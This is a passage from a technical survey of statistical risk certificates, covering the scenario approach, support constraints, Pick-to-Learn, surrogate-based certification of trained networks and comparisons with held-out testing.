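The last row is consistent with the tightness theorem, because tightness concerns the whole list of values ε(0), ε(1), ..., ε(N), not each value separately. Paccagnan and Tirlea's construction works with any increasing list as thresholds. Lowering one value in the 2023 list and leaving the rest alone makes the rule stop early more often, which raises the failure probability above δ. A list that is lower at k = 700 must therefore be higher somewhere else, as the 2026 list is at k = 10. The 2026 list is tight in the same sense, because the construction's failure probability tends to δ when it uses those values as thresholds.

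The best row also depends on k. For k = 10 and N = 1,000, it is row 506, which gives 1.97%, the lowest value that any choice of weights in this proof can reach. Equal weights come within 0.2 percentage points of that value and don't require guessing k in advance.

Garatti and Campi say that their choice is typically worse for moderate N and better as N grows. For useful certificates, any realistic data set counts as moderate. If k is a tenth of N and δ = 0.05, the 2026 bound is lower than the 2023 bound only when N is above 10³⁰. If k stays fixed while N grows, the 2026 bound is never lower, because the margin of the 2023 bound then shrinks like 1/N. The 2026 result settles a question about rates, but the 2023 bound is still the better one for computing a numerical value.

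### When the training error fails as an estimate

The ratio k/N exceeds the training error by the fraction of training examples that are selected but handled correctly. Garatti and Campi use convex hulls to show how much this excess can matter. Every training point lies in the hull of the training set, so the training error is always zero and k/N consists entirely of the excess.

If the points are drawn uniformly from a disc in the plane, the average number of corners grows like the cube root of N. For Gaussian points it grows only like √(ln N). The excess is then small compared with 1/√N, so the training error is as good an estimate as k/N, up to a margin of order 1/√N. The same is true of any method that selects at most a fixed number of examples besides the errors, such as convex optimisation with a fixed number of variables.

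For points from a ball in three dimensions, the number of corners grows like √N, so the excess shrinks as fast as the margin. In four dimensions, the number of corners grows like N^(3/5), so the risk shrinks only like N^(−2/5). For large N, the risk is then higher than the training error, which is zero, plus any fixed multiple of 1/√N. A certificate that adds such a margin to the training error would be false, but one that adds the same kind of margin to k/N remains valid.

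Points on a circle are the extreme case. The hull of N points on a circle is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. A new point on the circle falls outside the polygon with probability 1, so the risk is 100% however large N is, while the training error is zero. Every training point is a corner, so k = N and k/N equals the risk.

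## Optimisation under sampled constraints: the scenario approach

Campi and Garatti developed their bounds for engineering problems, in which the data determine a decision rather than a classifier. For example, a power grid operator must set each generator's output so that the power lines do not overload, without knowing exactly how much wind will blow.

Robust optimisation enforces such a constraint for every possible value of the uncertain quantity, which can raise the minimum value of the objective. Chance-constrained optimisation lets the constraint fail with a small probability, but the best such decision is usually very hard to compute. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, studied a third option, which is to draw N values of the uncertain quantity, called scenarios, and minimise the objective over decisions that satisfy the constraint for all of them. Standard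 software can solve this problem if it is convex, meaning that the objective is linear and each constraint allows a convex set of decisions.

The violation V of a decision is the probability that it breaks the constraint for a new scenario. If we treat the decision as a model and a broken constraint as an error, V is the risk. The training error is always zero, because the decision satisfies all N sampled constraints.

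### Support constraints

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, give a simple example. Draw N points (u, y) in the plane and find the band of smallest vertical height that contains them all. Three numbers describe the band: its half-height w, its slope a and its intercept b. The problem is to minimise w subject to

|y − (au + b)| ≤ w for every sampled point.

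Each point contributes one constraint, and V is the probability that a new point falls outside the band.

A support constraint is one whose removal changes the solution. The band's support constraints come from the three points that determine it, two on one edge and one between them on the other.

A convex problem with d variables and a unique solution has at most d support constraints. This follows from Helly's theorem, which says that if a finite collection of more than d convex regions in d dimensions has no common point, then some d + 1 of them have no common point. The N regions that the constraints allow and the region of decisions with a lower objective value than the solution have no common point, so some d + 1 of these regions have none. The region of better decisions must be one of the d + 1, because the solution lies in all the others. The remaining d constraints therefore rule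 out every better decision on their own, and removing any other constraint leaves the solution unchanged.

### The binomial tail

Campi and Garatti call a problem fully supported if it has exactly d support constraints with probability 1 whenever there are at least d scenarios. The band is fully supported if the points come from a continuous distribution. For fully supported problems, they found the exact distribution of the violation.

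Let α be the violation of the decision computed from only d scenarios. Now draw m scenarios, with m ≥ d. Each of the C(m, d) sets of d scenarios is equally likely to be the one that supports the solution. The first d scenarios support it exactly when the decision computed from them alone satisfies the other m − d constraints. For a given α, this has probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. Exactly one set supports the solution, so the probabilities add up to 1:

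C(m, d) × (mean of (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ) = 1, for every m ≥ d.

These equations give every moment of 1 − α, and the moments of a quantity between 0 and 1 determine its distribution, so the only solution is P(α ≤ t) = tᵈ, whatever the problem.

With N scenarios, the same argument gives the violation V the density C(N, d) × d × αᵈ⁻¹(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. This is also the density of the d-th smallest of N random numbers between 0 and 1. The d-th smallest number exceeds ε exactly when fewer than d of the numbers are at most ε, so

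P(V > ε) = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the same binomial tail that gives the held-out test bound. The certificate for a convex problem with d variables therefore equals the held-out bound for d − 1 errors on N fresh examples. With d = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is the bound for nine errors in 1,000 examples, which is 1.6%. The average violation is d/(N + 1), or 1.0%.

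In other convex problems, fewer than d scenarios may support the solution. Finding the smallest disc that contains all the points also involves three variables, but two points support the solution if they lie at opposite ends of a diameter. Campi and Garatti show that the binomial tail is then an upper bound on P(V > ε). They expand the solution into a ball until it touches enough constraints to behave like the solution of a fully supported problem. A new scenario counts as a violation if any part of the ball breaks its constraint, so the ball's violation is at least that of the original solution at its centre.

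### How many scenarios to draw

Since the theorem needs only d, N and δ, the user can choose N before drawing any data. For the band, 1,650 points are enough to guarantee that it contains at least 99% of the distribution, with δ = 0.00001. The table gives the number of scenarios for ten variables at the same δ, next to the number that an earlier bound required:

| Allowed violation ε | Binomial tail | Earlier bound |
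|---|---|---|
| 10% | 285 | 579 |
| 5% | 581 | 1,344 |
| 1% | 2,942 | 8,675 |
| 0.5% | 5,895 | 18,943 |

The number of scenarios needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε but depends only weakly on δ. For a violation probability ε of 1%, about 1,570 scenarios are enough at δ = 0.05, and reducing δ to 10⁻⁵ less than doubles that number. The number of uncertain quantities does not affect how many scenarios are needed.

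The earlier bound was C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ, which is also the basic sample compression bound. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, explain why the two bounds match. They treat scenario optimisation as a learning problem in which every scenario has the label "satisfied". The support constraints form a compression set, and the reconstruction function solves the problem again with only those constraints. The compression bound then applies and gives 5.6% for ten variables and 1,000 scenarios.

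The exact formula follows if, with probability 1, exactly one set of d examples rebuilds a model that fits the whole sample. The union bound adds the probabilities of C(N, d) events that could overlap. When the set is unique, exactly one of these events occurs, which determines the distribution of α.

Margellos and colleagues also cover the case in which the user discards r scenarios to lower the objective value, provided the final decision violates all of them. The binomial tail then runs up to r + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(r + d − 1, r). In the example with ten variables, discarding ten scenarios raises the certificate from 1.6% to 4.9%.

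### Counting support constraints after solving

Many problems have far fewer support constraints than variables. Campi and Garatti (2018), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, drew 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and computed the smallest sphere that contains them. The centre and radius make 101 variables, so the binomial tail bounds the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere by 15.2% at δ = 0.000001. But only 28 points touched the sphere, and a bound based on this number was 6.7%. The true probability was 3.7%. In 500 repetitions, the number of support points ranged from 20 to 43 and the bound always held.

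The bound comes from almost the same equation as the 2023 preference bound, with δ/(N + 1) in place of δ/N and one more term in the sum. In the example with ten variables, 1,000 scenarios and δ = 0.05, it gives 1.1% if the solution has three support constraints, 1.6% if it has six and 2.2% if it has ten. The binomial tail gives 1.6% regardless of the number of support constraints. The new bound can't be lower than the binomial tail bound in every case, because the binomial tail is exact for fully supported problems.

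The binomial tail bound requires a limit on the number of support constraints that is known before the user sees the data. In a convex problem, the number of variables provides this limit. The wait-and-judge bound needs no such limit and applies even with infinitely many variables. However, the user learns the certificate only after solving the problem and counting the support constraints, typically by removing each constraint that touches the solution in turn and re-solving.

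The observed number of support constraints cannot validly replace d in the binomial tail. Campi and Garatti give a counterexample with two variables and two kinds of constraint, here called strict and mild. A scenario is strict with probability p. If the sample contains at most one strict scenario, the solution has a single support constraint but violates almost all other strict ones, so V is at least p. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the binomial tail for one variable would certify a violation probability of 0.30%. If p is just above that, the sample contains no strict scenario in 5% of draws and exactly one in another 15%, so the certificate would fail in 20% of draws instead of 5%. The correct wait-and-judge bound for one support constraint is higher to allow for this.

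The counterexample also shows that δ does not bound the failure rate among samples with a given number of support constraints. If p is above the wait-and-judge bound for one support constraint, the certificate fails for every sample with exactly one. The theorem guarantees only that such samples are rare.

### Power dispatch under uncertain wind

Grid operators typically have five minutes to compute a new dispatch, the plan that sets each generator's output. In *Accelerating Chance-constrained SCED via Scenario Compression*, Zhang and Xie (2024) treat errors in the wind forecast as scenarios. They choose each generator's planned output and the share of any forecast error it will absorb. On a standard test grid with 118 nodes, every scenario adds 372 limits on power lines, 108 on generator capacity and 108 on how fast the generators can change their output, so 300 scenarios produce 176,400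 constraints.

For a fixed decision, each of these limits is linear in the forecast errors, so it reaches its maximum over the scenarios at a corner of their convex hull. A decision that satisfies the limits at the corners therefore satisfies them at every scenario. Zhang and Xie keep only the corner scenarios, which gives the same solution with fewer constraints.

The limits can fail only if a new forecast error falls outside the hull, and the number of corners bounds the probability of that before anyone solves the problem. This bound is usually looser than the one from support scenarios, because a hull tends to have more corners than the solution has support scenarios. With 300 scenarios and δ = 0.05, 30 corners give a bound of about 16%, while five support scenarios give 4.6%.

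### Degenerate and non-convex problems

The wait-and-judge theorem assumes that the problem is non-degenerate, meaning that, with probability 1, the support constraints alone give the same solution as all N constraints. Suppose the data contain two copies of a point that limits how narrow the band can be. Removing either copy changes nothing, so neither is a support constraint, but removing both would allow a narrower band. Counting support constraints then understates how many examples determine the solution.

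Degeneracy requires a coincidence in convex problems, such as repeated data or too many constraints meeting at one point, but it is common in non-convex ones. For example, if two obstacles each block the same shorter route, removing either one leaves the route blocked, so neither counts as a support constraint.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) avoided the assumption by counting the scenarios in a subset that reproduces the decision. Such a subset is a compression set, so a general compression bound applies, though this bound is much looser than the preference bound. In *Non-convex scenario optimization*, Garatti (2024) extended the sharper wait-and-judge results to non-convex problems and to decisions that do not come from optimisation.

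The sharper bound still holds because of the preference property. If adding a satisfied constraint never changes the decision, then the smallest subset of scenarios that reproduces the decision, with a fixed rule for ties, has preference. The preference bound then limits V, because a new scenario whose constraint the decision violates changes the subset. Finding the smallest subset can be hard, but any subset that reproduces the decision gives a valid, though possibly looser, certificate. An algorithm that stops at a local optimum may not meet the condition on satisfied constraints, because an extra one can lead it to a different optimum.

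Some non-convex problems still allow a certificate in advance. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints of the form f(x) + z ≤ 0, where z is uncertain and does not depend on the decision x. For each constraint, only the largest sampled value of z matters, however complicated f is, so with five constraints at most five scenarios determine which decisions are allowed. At N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the violation of every allowed decision, optimal or not, is then at most 0.9%.

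### Which decision rules can learn

For classifiers with two labels, a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for learning, and so is a compression scheme of bounded size. For rules that turn sampled constraints into a decision, both conditions are still sufficient, but Berger and Jungers (2025) found in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* that neither is necessary for the rule to be PAC. A rule is PAC if, for any ε and δ, some number of scenarios is enough to keep the violation at or below ε with probability 1 − δ under every distribution.

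One can apply the VC dimension by treating each decision as a classifier that separates the constraints it satisfies from those it violates. This VC dimension can be infinite even for a convex problem with two variables. The rule is still PAC in that case, because the problem is convex and has only two variables.

Their example without a compression scheme uses whole numbers. Each constraint forbids one number, and the rule returns 1 plus the sum of all the forbidden numbers in the sample. This decision satisfies every sampled constraint and can violate at most one other, so the VC dimension is 1 and the rule is PAC. But if the forbidden numbers are distinct powers of two, every subset has a different sum. The rule can then produce 2ᵏ decisions from k numbers, while compression sets of at most d examples can distinguish at most (k + 1)ᵈ, which is fewer than 2ᵏ when k is large.

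This rule is unstable, because adding a satisfied constraint changes the sum. Berger and Jungers also consider a stable rule, which returns the smallest number not forbidden. Getting the answer 50 by running the rule again requires all 50 constraints that forbid 0 to 49. A separate reconstruction function needs only the constraint that forbids 49, since it can add 1. It is still an open question whether every stable PAC rule has a compression scheme of this more general kind.

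They also found that a rule can be PAC only if its dVC dimension is finite. A rule shatters a set of constraints if, for any sample from the set, the rule's decision satisfies the sampled constraints and violates all the others in the set. The dVC dimension is the size of the largest set that the rule shatters. If it is infinite, then for any N we can take a shattered set of 2N constraints, all equally likely. A sample of N includes at most half of them, so the violation is at least 50%. A finite dVC dimension is not sufficient, because one of their stable rules has a dVC dimension of at most 2 but is not PAC.

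The paper applies both results to planning a path around a barrier that appears at a random angle. The shortest path has an infinite dVC dimension, so no number of sampled barriers guarantees that it is safe for every distribution. If the path must be a parabola, a single barrier determines the shortest one, so the compression bound applies and the rule is PAC.

*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) applies compression to a neural network used to check whether a system, such as a controlled machine, stays safe. The network learns a function of the system's state that is at most zero at every starting state and positive in the unsafe region. If the function rises slowly enough along a trajectory, the system cannot reach the unsafe region within the time limit. Each training example is a whole trajectory, and the bound limits the probability that the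 function fails this test on a new trajectory. Training the network is a non-convex problem, and retraining it without each trajectory in turn would be slow, so the paper's algorithm finds a compression set during training.

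## Pick-to-Learn: turning any learning algorithm into a compression

Support vector machines and convex programs have small compression sets because only a few examples determine their solutions. In gradient descent on a neural network, every example shifts the weights a little, so leaving any of them out gives a different network. Rebuilding the original network requires the full data set, so the complexity k equals N and the preference bound is 100%.

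Pick-to-Learn avoids this by changing how the network is trained. It produced the small compression sets in the 2025 experiments on digits and product reviews. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti introduced it in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* (2023). It puts an ordinary learning algorithm inside a loop that adds one training example at a time and stops once the model handles all the remaining examples. They intended it for problems where data are scarce or costly, such as tests in which engineers bombard spacesuits with particles.

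### The algorithm

The user supplies an initial model h₀ and a learning algorithm L, which turns any list of examples into a model. The user also chooses a test that each example passes or fails under a given model, and a ranking of the examples by how badly that model handles them. Every failing example must rank worse than every passing one.

For a classifier with two labels, Pick-to-Learn can rank examples by their cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An example fails if its loss is above ln 2, meaning that this probability is below one half. For a model that predicts a number, Pick-to-Learn can rank examples by the size of the error, and an example fails if that size exceeds a tolerance γ.

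The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty list T and the model h₀.
2. Check all examples outside T. If they all pass, stop and return the current model and T.
3. Otherwise, find the example outside T that the current model handles worst.
4. Add it to the end of T.
5. Run L on T to get a new model, and go back to step 2.

T is the compression set, and k is its length. The final model may still fail on some examples in T, but k already counts those. The loop always ends, because T grows in every round. In the worst case, T includes all N examples and the bound is 100%.

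### Why the selection has preference

The original proof of preference covers about a page. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give a shorter one.

Suppose the algorithm selects the list T from a data set D, and let D′ be any subset of D that contains T. The runs on D and D′ both start from h₀ with an empty list. If they have made the same picks in the same order so far, L has received the same list in both runs and returned the same model. The run on D next picks the worst-handled example left in D. That example belongs to T, so it is also in D′. The examples left in D′ are a subset of those left in D, so it is the worst one there too, and both runs pick it. When the run on D stops, every example outside T passes, including those in D′, so the run on D′ stops as well. Both runs therefore select T, which is the preference property.

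The proof requires only that L always return the same model for the same list. L can therefore be gradient descent on a network with millions of weights, even if it stops far from a minimum, as long as the user fixes the random seed beforehand. The ranking also needs a fixed rule for ties, so that there is always a single worst example.

T also contains every training example on which the final model fails. By the earlier argument for rules with preference, a failure on a new example z therefore changes the selection. The risk is then at most the probability of change of compression, so the bound ε(k) applies. The risk can be smaller than this probability, because the algorithm may pick z early on even though the final model would have handled it correctly.

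### A run by hand

Suppose the data are five numbers between 0 and 1, with 0.12 and 0.27 labeled "no" and 0.41, 0.58 and 0.93 labeled "yes". A model answers "yes" to any number at or above its threshold and "no" to the rest. The initial model h₀ has threshold 1, so it answers "no" to all five. L moves the threshold to the smallest "yes" example in its list. An example fails if the model gets its label wrong, and the worst failure is the one farthest from the threshold.

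Under h₀ the three "yes" examples fail, at distances of 0.59, 0.42 and 0.07 from the threshold. The algorithm picks the example at 0.41, and L moves the threshold there. The other four examples now pass, so the algorithm stops with k = 1.

With 1,000 examples the run is just as short, because the first pick is always the smallest "yes" example. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the preference bound ε(1) is 0.68%. At that error rate, the probability of exactly one error in 1,000 tosses is 0.0073. Multiplying this by Nε = 6.8 gives about 0.05, which satisfies the equation for ε(k). Without preference, the bound for one selected example was 1.7%. The 2023 paper used the two-sided version of the equation, which gives 0.78%.

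The bound depends heavily on the ranking. If the algorithm instead picked the failing example closest to the threshold, it would pick 0.93, then 0.58, then 0.41, and end with the same model but k = 3. With 1,000 examples, 600 of them labelled "yes", it would pick all 600, and the bound would be 65% instead of 0.68%.

### What the user can choose

**The initial model.** The user can train h₀ on part of the data, run the loop on the rest, and count only the rest as N. This lowers the bound if the better h₀ reduces the picks enough to make up for the smaller N. Suppose the loop starts from a poor h₀ and picks 100 of 1,000 examples, which gives a bound of 13.2%. If training h₀ on 500 of those examples cuts the picks to 20 of the other 500, the bound falls to about 7%. Paccagnan and colleagues got their best bounds on samples of 1,000 digits by using half for h₀, and the test error barely depended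 on the share used.

The ranking may depend on the current model and on T, but not on the remaining examples. More elaborate rules for choosing one example at a time add nothing, because Paccagnan and colleagues proved that any such rule with the preference property amounts to a ranking.

**The stopping rule.** Waiting until every remaining example passes can take many picks. The 2025 paper lets the loop stop earlier, for example after a number of picks fixed in advance. The certificate is then ε(k), where k is the number of picks plus the number of remaining examples that fail.

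This count also shows when another pick helps. The picked example is normally one of the failures, so k stays the same if retraining changes nothing else. It falls by one for each other failure that retraining fixes and rises by one for each new failure that it causes. If L always returned h₀, the algorithm would collect the examples on which h₀ fails, and the bound would be slightly higher than the one from an ordinary held-out test of h₀.

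The user can also record the model after every pick and keep the one with the lowest bound, but must then divide δ by N. With N = 1,000, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, this raises the bound from 2.2% to 3.3%. A user who tries several learning algorithms on the same data must similarly divide δ by the number of attempts.

Each round can continue training from the previous round's weights, which is called a warm start. The guarantee still holds because those weights depend only on earlier picks, which T lists in order. With a warm start, each round needs fewer training steps, and adding one example changes the model less, which helps the loop finish sooner.

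**Running time.** The loop retrains the model after every pick, even with warm starts. On 1,000 digits, one run took two minutes on a laptop, PAC-Bayes training took four minutes, and ordinary training followed by a held-out test took five seconds. Adding several examples per round saves time and leaves the bound valid, because it amounts to picking them one by one and retraining less often. But the later picks in a round come from an outdated model, so k may end up larger.

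### Control problems

The 2025 paper applies the algorithm to four kinds of control problem. In these problems, each example is a random disturbance or a set of uncertain physical parameters, and the model is a controller or a region.

One task was to draw a region that contains the state of an oscillating system at a set time when its starting point is uncertain. Paccagnan and colleagues simulated 2,000 final states and used 200 of them to fit an initial region. The loop then repeatedly added the state farthest outside, according to a fitted polynomial, and refitted the region. At δ = 0.01, the certified upper bound on the probability that a new state falls outside averaged 3.4%. This corresponds to about 36 picks from the remaining 1,800 states.

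They compared the region with two others that had a certificate of about the same size, one from a held-out test and one from conformal prediction, which uses held-back examples to set the size of a region. The typical area was 0.36 for Pick-to-Learn and 0.41 for each of the other two. The other two methods also had a small advantage, because each could use the best of nine ways to split the data without any correction to δ.

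In another test, they tuned a simple controller on 128 recorded disturbance sequences and bounded the probability that its cost would exceed a fixed limit. The average certificate was 29.4%, and the actual probability was 16.4%. With a PAC-Bayes method, the certificate was 35.3% and the actual probability 17.9%. A certificate of 29.4% corresponds to about 21 picks out of 127, or 16%, almost exactly the actual probability. The gap between the two therefore comes mainly from the small sample rather than from unnecessary picks.

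The third problem was to fly a drone to a target without entering unsafe areas. A standard approach estimates a set of simplified models that includes the true system with high confidence, then plans for the worst of them. With 50 recorded disturbance sequences, this approach certified a 38% chance of success. Paccagnan and colleagues then used it as the inner learner L and lowered the required confidence to 50%, since the certificate from Pick-to-Learn does not depend on the set containing the true system. The certified chance of success rose above 64%.

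The certified property can also include a number learned from the data. In the last problem, the physical parameters of a machine were uncertain, and the controller had to limit the effect of random disturbances on its output. The limit was the worst effect among the selected parameter settings, and the certificate bounds the probability that a new setting exceeds it. A standard method looked for one proof of stability that covered all 10,000 sampled settings, and it failed when the uncertainty was large. Pick-to-Learn designed only for the selected settings, so it could use a separate proof for each, and it still found good controllers.

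#### A spacecraft landing

*Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (Kong, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to correct a controller designed on a simplified model. Covariance steering plans the average path of a vehicle and the spread around it. To keep the calculation tractable, it treats the motion as linear and the noise as Gaussian. For a spacecraft descending under uncertain gravity, a controller designed for a failure rate of at most 5% failed in 9.6% of 1,000 detailed simulations.

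Their loop runs the controller on a fixed set of simulated conditions and picks the run with the most violations. It then tightens the limits in the simplified model, computes a new controller and repeats until every run it hasn't picked succeeds. With 600 simulations and δ = 0.001, the certificate was 4.9%, corresponding to about ten picks. The corrected controller failed in 3.1% of the 1,000 test simulations.

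Kong and colleagues tuned the amount of tightening on a separate batch, as the theorem requires. But they added simulations 100 at a time and stopped when the certificate first fell below 5%. They argue that each stage has its own valid guarantee, which is true of a stage fixed in advance, but a guarantee for whichever stage the procedure stops at needs a union bound. Dividing δ among six stages would raise the certificate slightly above 5%.

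Fresh simulations also required only computing time, so a held-out test was easy to run in this case. The 31 failures in 1,000 test runs give a bound of about 5.2% at the same δ.

### Sequences of tasks and Gaussian processes

In continual learning, one model learns a series of tasks without access to all the earlier data, and neural networks tend to forget earlier tasks. A common remedy is to store a small buffer of old examples and keep training on them. In *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning*, Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues (2025) run a modified Pick-to-Learn on each new task together with the buffer. They give old examples more weight so that the new task does not dominate.

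With these modifications, the simple argument for preference no longer works. Training keeps the model with the lowest bound, and finding that model requires the whole data set, so the picked examples alone are no longer enough to rebuild it. A message therefore records the number of training steps on each task, and a second compression set covers the examples picked from the buffer. The resulting bound is of the older kind, which does not use preference, and it holds for all tasks at once.

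On the CIFAR-10 photographs, split into five tasks, the method reached an average accuracy of 94.5% with a vision transformer, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2.1 points on average. Ordinary training with a buffer reached 94.0%, with a drop of 6.1 points on earlier tasks, and the most accurate competing method reached 95.0%, with a drop of 3.8. Without a buffer, the accuracy was 27.6%. The certificates were non-vacuous and tracked the test errors. They were tighter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training examples per class, than on CIFAR-100, which has 500.

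When the model also knew which task each input came from, the advantage disappeared, and plain training without a buffer was slightly more accurate (99.2% compared with 99.0%).

Marks and Paccagnan extended the method in 2025 to approximations of Gaussian processes, which predict a value together with its uncertainty. These approximations suit the loop well because they can incorporate a new example with a quick update instead of retraining.

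### Models trained in other ways

Pick-to-Learn certifies only the model that its loop produces. It cannot certify a network already trained on all the data, and it is impractical for a network that takes too much compute to retrain dozens of times.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) certifies such a network, the target, by training a second one, the surrogate, with a method that provides a certificate. The inequality that extended the Occam bound from a compressed model to the original then bounds the target's risk by the surrogate's certificate plus a binomial bound on how often the two networks disagree. The disagreement bound uses unlabelled examples that were not used to train either network. The target can be any classifier, trained by any method.

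They tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST with a test error of 0.5% and an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%. The table shows the upper bounds on the target's error for different surrogates:

| How they trained the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| On a random subset of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| As a short description added to a pretrained network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
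| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes, with a pretrained network as the prior centre | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| On a subset chosen by the best of several other selection methods | 21.5% | 81.7% |

Norm-based bounds for the same targets were vacuous, exceeding 100% by many orders of magnitude. A bound based on dividing up the input space was 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, which is about the error rate of random guessing.

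The lowest bounds rely on held-out testing. A network trained on a random subset gets its certificate from an ordinary held-out test on the remaining examples. On CIFAR-10, two other surrogates come close to being held-out tests. The short description took only about 0.03 kilobytes and hardly improved the pretrained network, and the KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound was only 1.6 nats.

The inequality also counts an error twice when the surrogate is wrong and the target is right, because the example adds to both the surrogate's risk and the disagreement. The bound is therefore at least twice the surrogate's risk, minus the target's risk. The PAC-Bayes surrogate had a test error of 11.3% on CIFAR-10, so even with unlimited data its bound for the target would be around 17% or higher.

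The method also needs unlabelled examples from the same source. After removing a validation set, Bazinet and colleagues set aside 20% of the remaining training data for this, about 10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10. These images had labels, and testing the targets directly on them would have given bounds of about 0.7% and 6.4%, at the test errors above and δ = 0.01. The approach is therefore useful mainly when inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive. It works less well for the cross-entropy loss, for which the practical version of the theorem needs labels.

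#### Matching the surrogate to the target

The surrogate can also learn from the unlabelled examples, using the target's predictions as labels. This should reduce disagreement, but it makes the surrogate depend on the examples used to measure disagreement, so the disagreement bound must also include the description length. Bazinet and colleagues tried this on Amazon product reviews with a loss that is always below 0.18. For DistilBERT, the target's test loss was 0.012 and the bound was 0.059. For GPT-2, the test loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152, which is close to the largest possible loss.

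A bound on how often two models disagree can be informative even when neither model has a useful risk bound. Rounding a network's weights to a few bits saves memory and time but may change its predictions. For 4-bit versions of both language models, the best disagreement bounds were about 2%. Replacing the original with the rounded version therefore raises the risk by at most about two percentage points, although the risk itself still has no useful bound. Rounding to 2 bits greatly reduced accuracy.

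## Training-set bounds against held-out testing

Training-set bounds and held-out tests can be compared on the certificate, the true risk of the final model, and the gap between the two. A method can do better on one and worse on another. Someone who must show that the risk is below a limit needs a low certificate, while someone who uses the model needs a low true risk. A small gap does not by itself make a method good, because a model that guesses binary labels by coin flip has a true risk of 50%, and a certificate of 50% for it has no gap.

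A held-out test gives a bound close to the true risk, but the model it applies to was trained on fewer examples and may be worse. Experimenters can measure the true risk closely with a large extra test set that none of the methods uses.

### A thousand digits

In their 2023 paper, Paccagnan and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into 60 data sets of 1,000. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 600 units on each set to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They compared Pick-to-Learn, which trains on the worst-handled examples one at a time, with PAC-Bayes training and with ordinary training followed by a binomial test bound.

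Each method used a share of the 1,000 examples for initial training. In Pick-to-Learn this share trained the starting model, in PAC-Bayes the centre of the prior, and in the held-out method the final model. Paccagnan and colleagues tried several shares and reported the one with the lowest average certificate. The table shows averages at δ = 3.5%, with the true risk measured on the 10,000 MNIST test images:

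| Method | Share for initial training | Certificate | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 50% | 14.3% | 7.2% | 7.1 points |
| Held-out test | 70% | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5.0 points |
| PAC-Bayes | 60% | 17.7% | 8.8% | 8.9 points |

The held-out test had the lowest certificate and the smallest gap, and Pick-to-Learn had the lowest error. At every share, Pick-to-Learn's error matched that of a model trained in the ordinary way on all 1,000 examples, which the held-out method cannot certify. The PAC-Bayes networks were no better than the held-out ones, although their posteriors could use all the data. Paccagnan and colleagues conclude that the extra examples served to certify the model rather than improve it.

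A certificate of 14.3% from 500 examples corresponds to picking about 47 of them, or 9.4%. About two points of Pick-to-Learn's gap therefore come from picking more examples than the model's error rate requires, and the other five come from the small sample.

The certificates for the two rival methods are somewhat too low because they omit a union bound over the hyperparameter search. Paccagnan and colleagues acknowledge that the search formally calls for one, but they left it out to give the rivals an advantage. For the held-out method, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, momentum and dropout on each data set and kept the one with the lowest bound. They tried at least 144 for PAC-Bayes and one for Pick-to-Learn. For the held-out method, dividing δ by 24 gives about 0.0015. At δ = 0.001, its average certificate was 15.5%, so a corrected one would be around 15%, only slightly above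 Pick-to-Learn's 14.3%. Choosing the share by its bound would need a correction too, for all three methods.

### A regression task

Pick-to-Learn did much better in the second experiment. The task was to predict y from x, where y is a wavy curve plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A prediction counts as an error if it misses by more than 0.1. Paccagnan and colleagues drew 100 data sets of 200 examples, trained a network with six hidden units on each, and measured the risk on 20,000 further examples. Both methods did best when they used 30% of the data for initial training:

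| Method | Certificate | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 17.2% | 6.4% | 10.8 points |
| Held-out test | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.7 points |

The noise alone exceeds 0.1 in 4.6% of cases, so no model can have a lower risk, and Pick-to-Learn comes within two percentage points of that minimum. Its certificate is lower than the held-out test's because its model is better, even though the gap between its certificate and its measured risk is larger. Three of the 100 held-out certificates were below the model's measured risk, about as many as δ = 3.5% allows.

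Paccagnan and colleagues explain the result by the choice of examples. Gradient descent does not directly enforce the tolerance of 0.1 on every error, but the loop keeps adding the examples whose errors exceed it. The comparison also favours Pick-to-Learn because it ran with a learning rate of 0.1, while the held-out method could choose only among rates up to 0.01, with the same 1,000 passes over the data per training run. The held-out networks may therefore have been undertrained. Pick-to-Learn's advantage persisted for every share and for data sets of 500 examples, but undertraining could still explain it.

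### Thirty examples

Holding data out should hurt most when there are only a few dozen examples. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using artificial problems with two labels and about 30 to 60 points on a line.

Foong and colleagues wanted to know how low each bound could go in principle, so they tuned the whole learning method for each bound. They used 80,000 artificial data sets to train neural networks that read a data set and output a classifier. The networks for PAC-Bayes output a prior and a posterior and learned to minimize the certificate, while the networks for the held-out test learned to minimize the test error. Foong and colleagues then computed certificates at δ = 10% on 1,024 tasks that they had not used for tuning.

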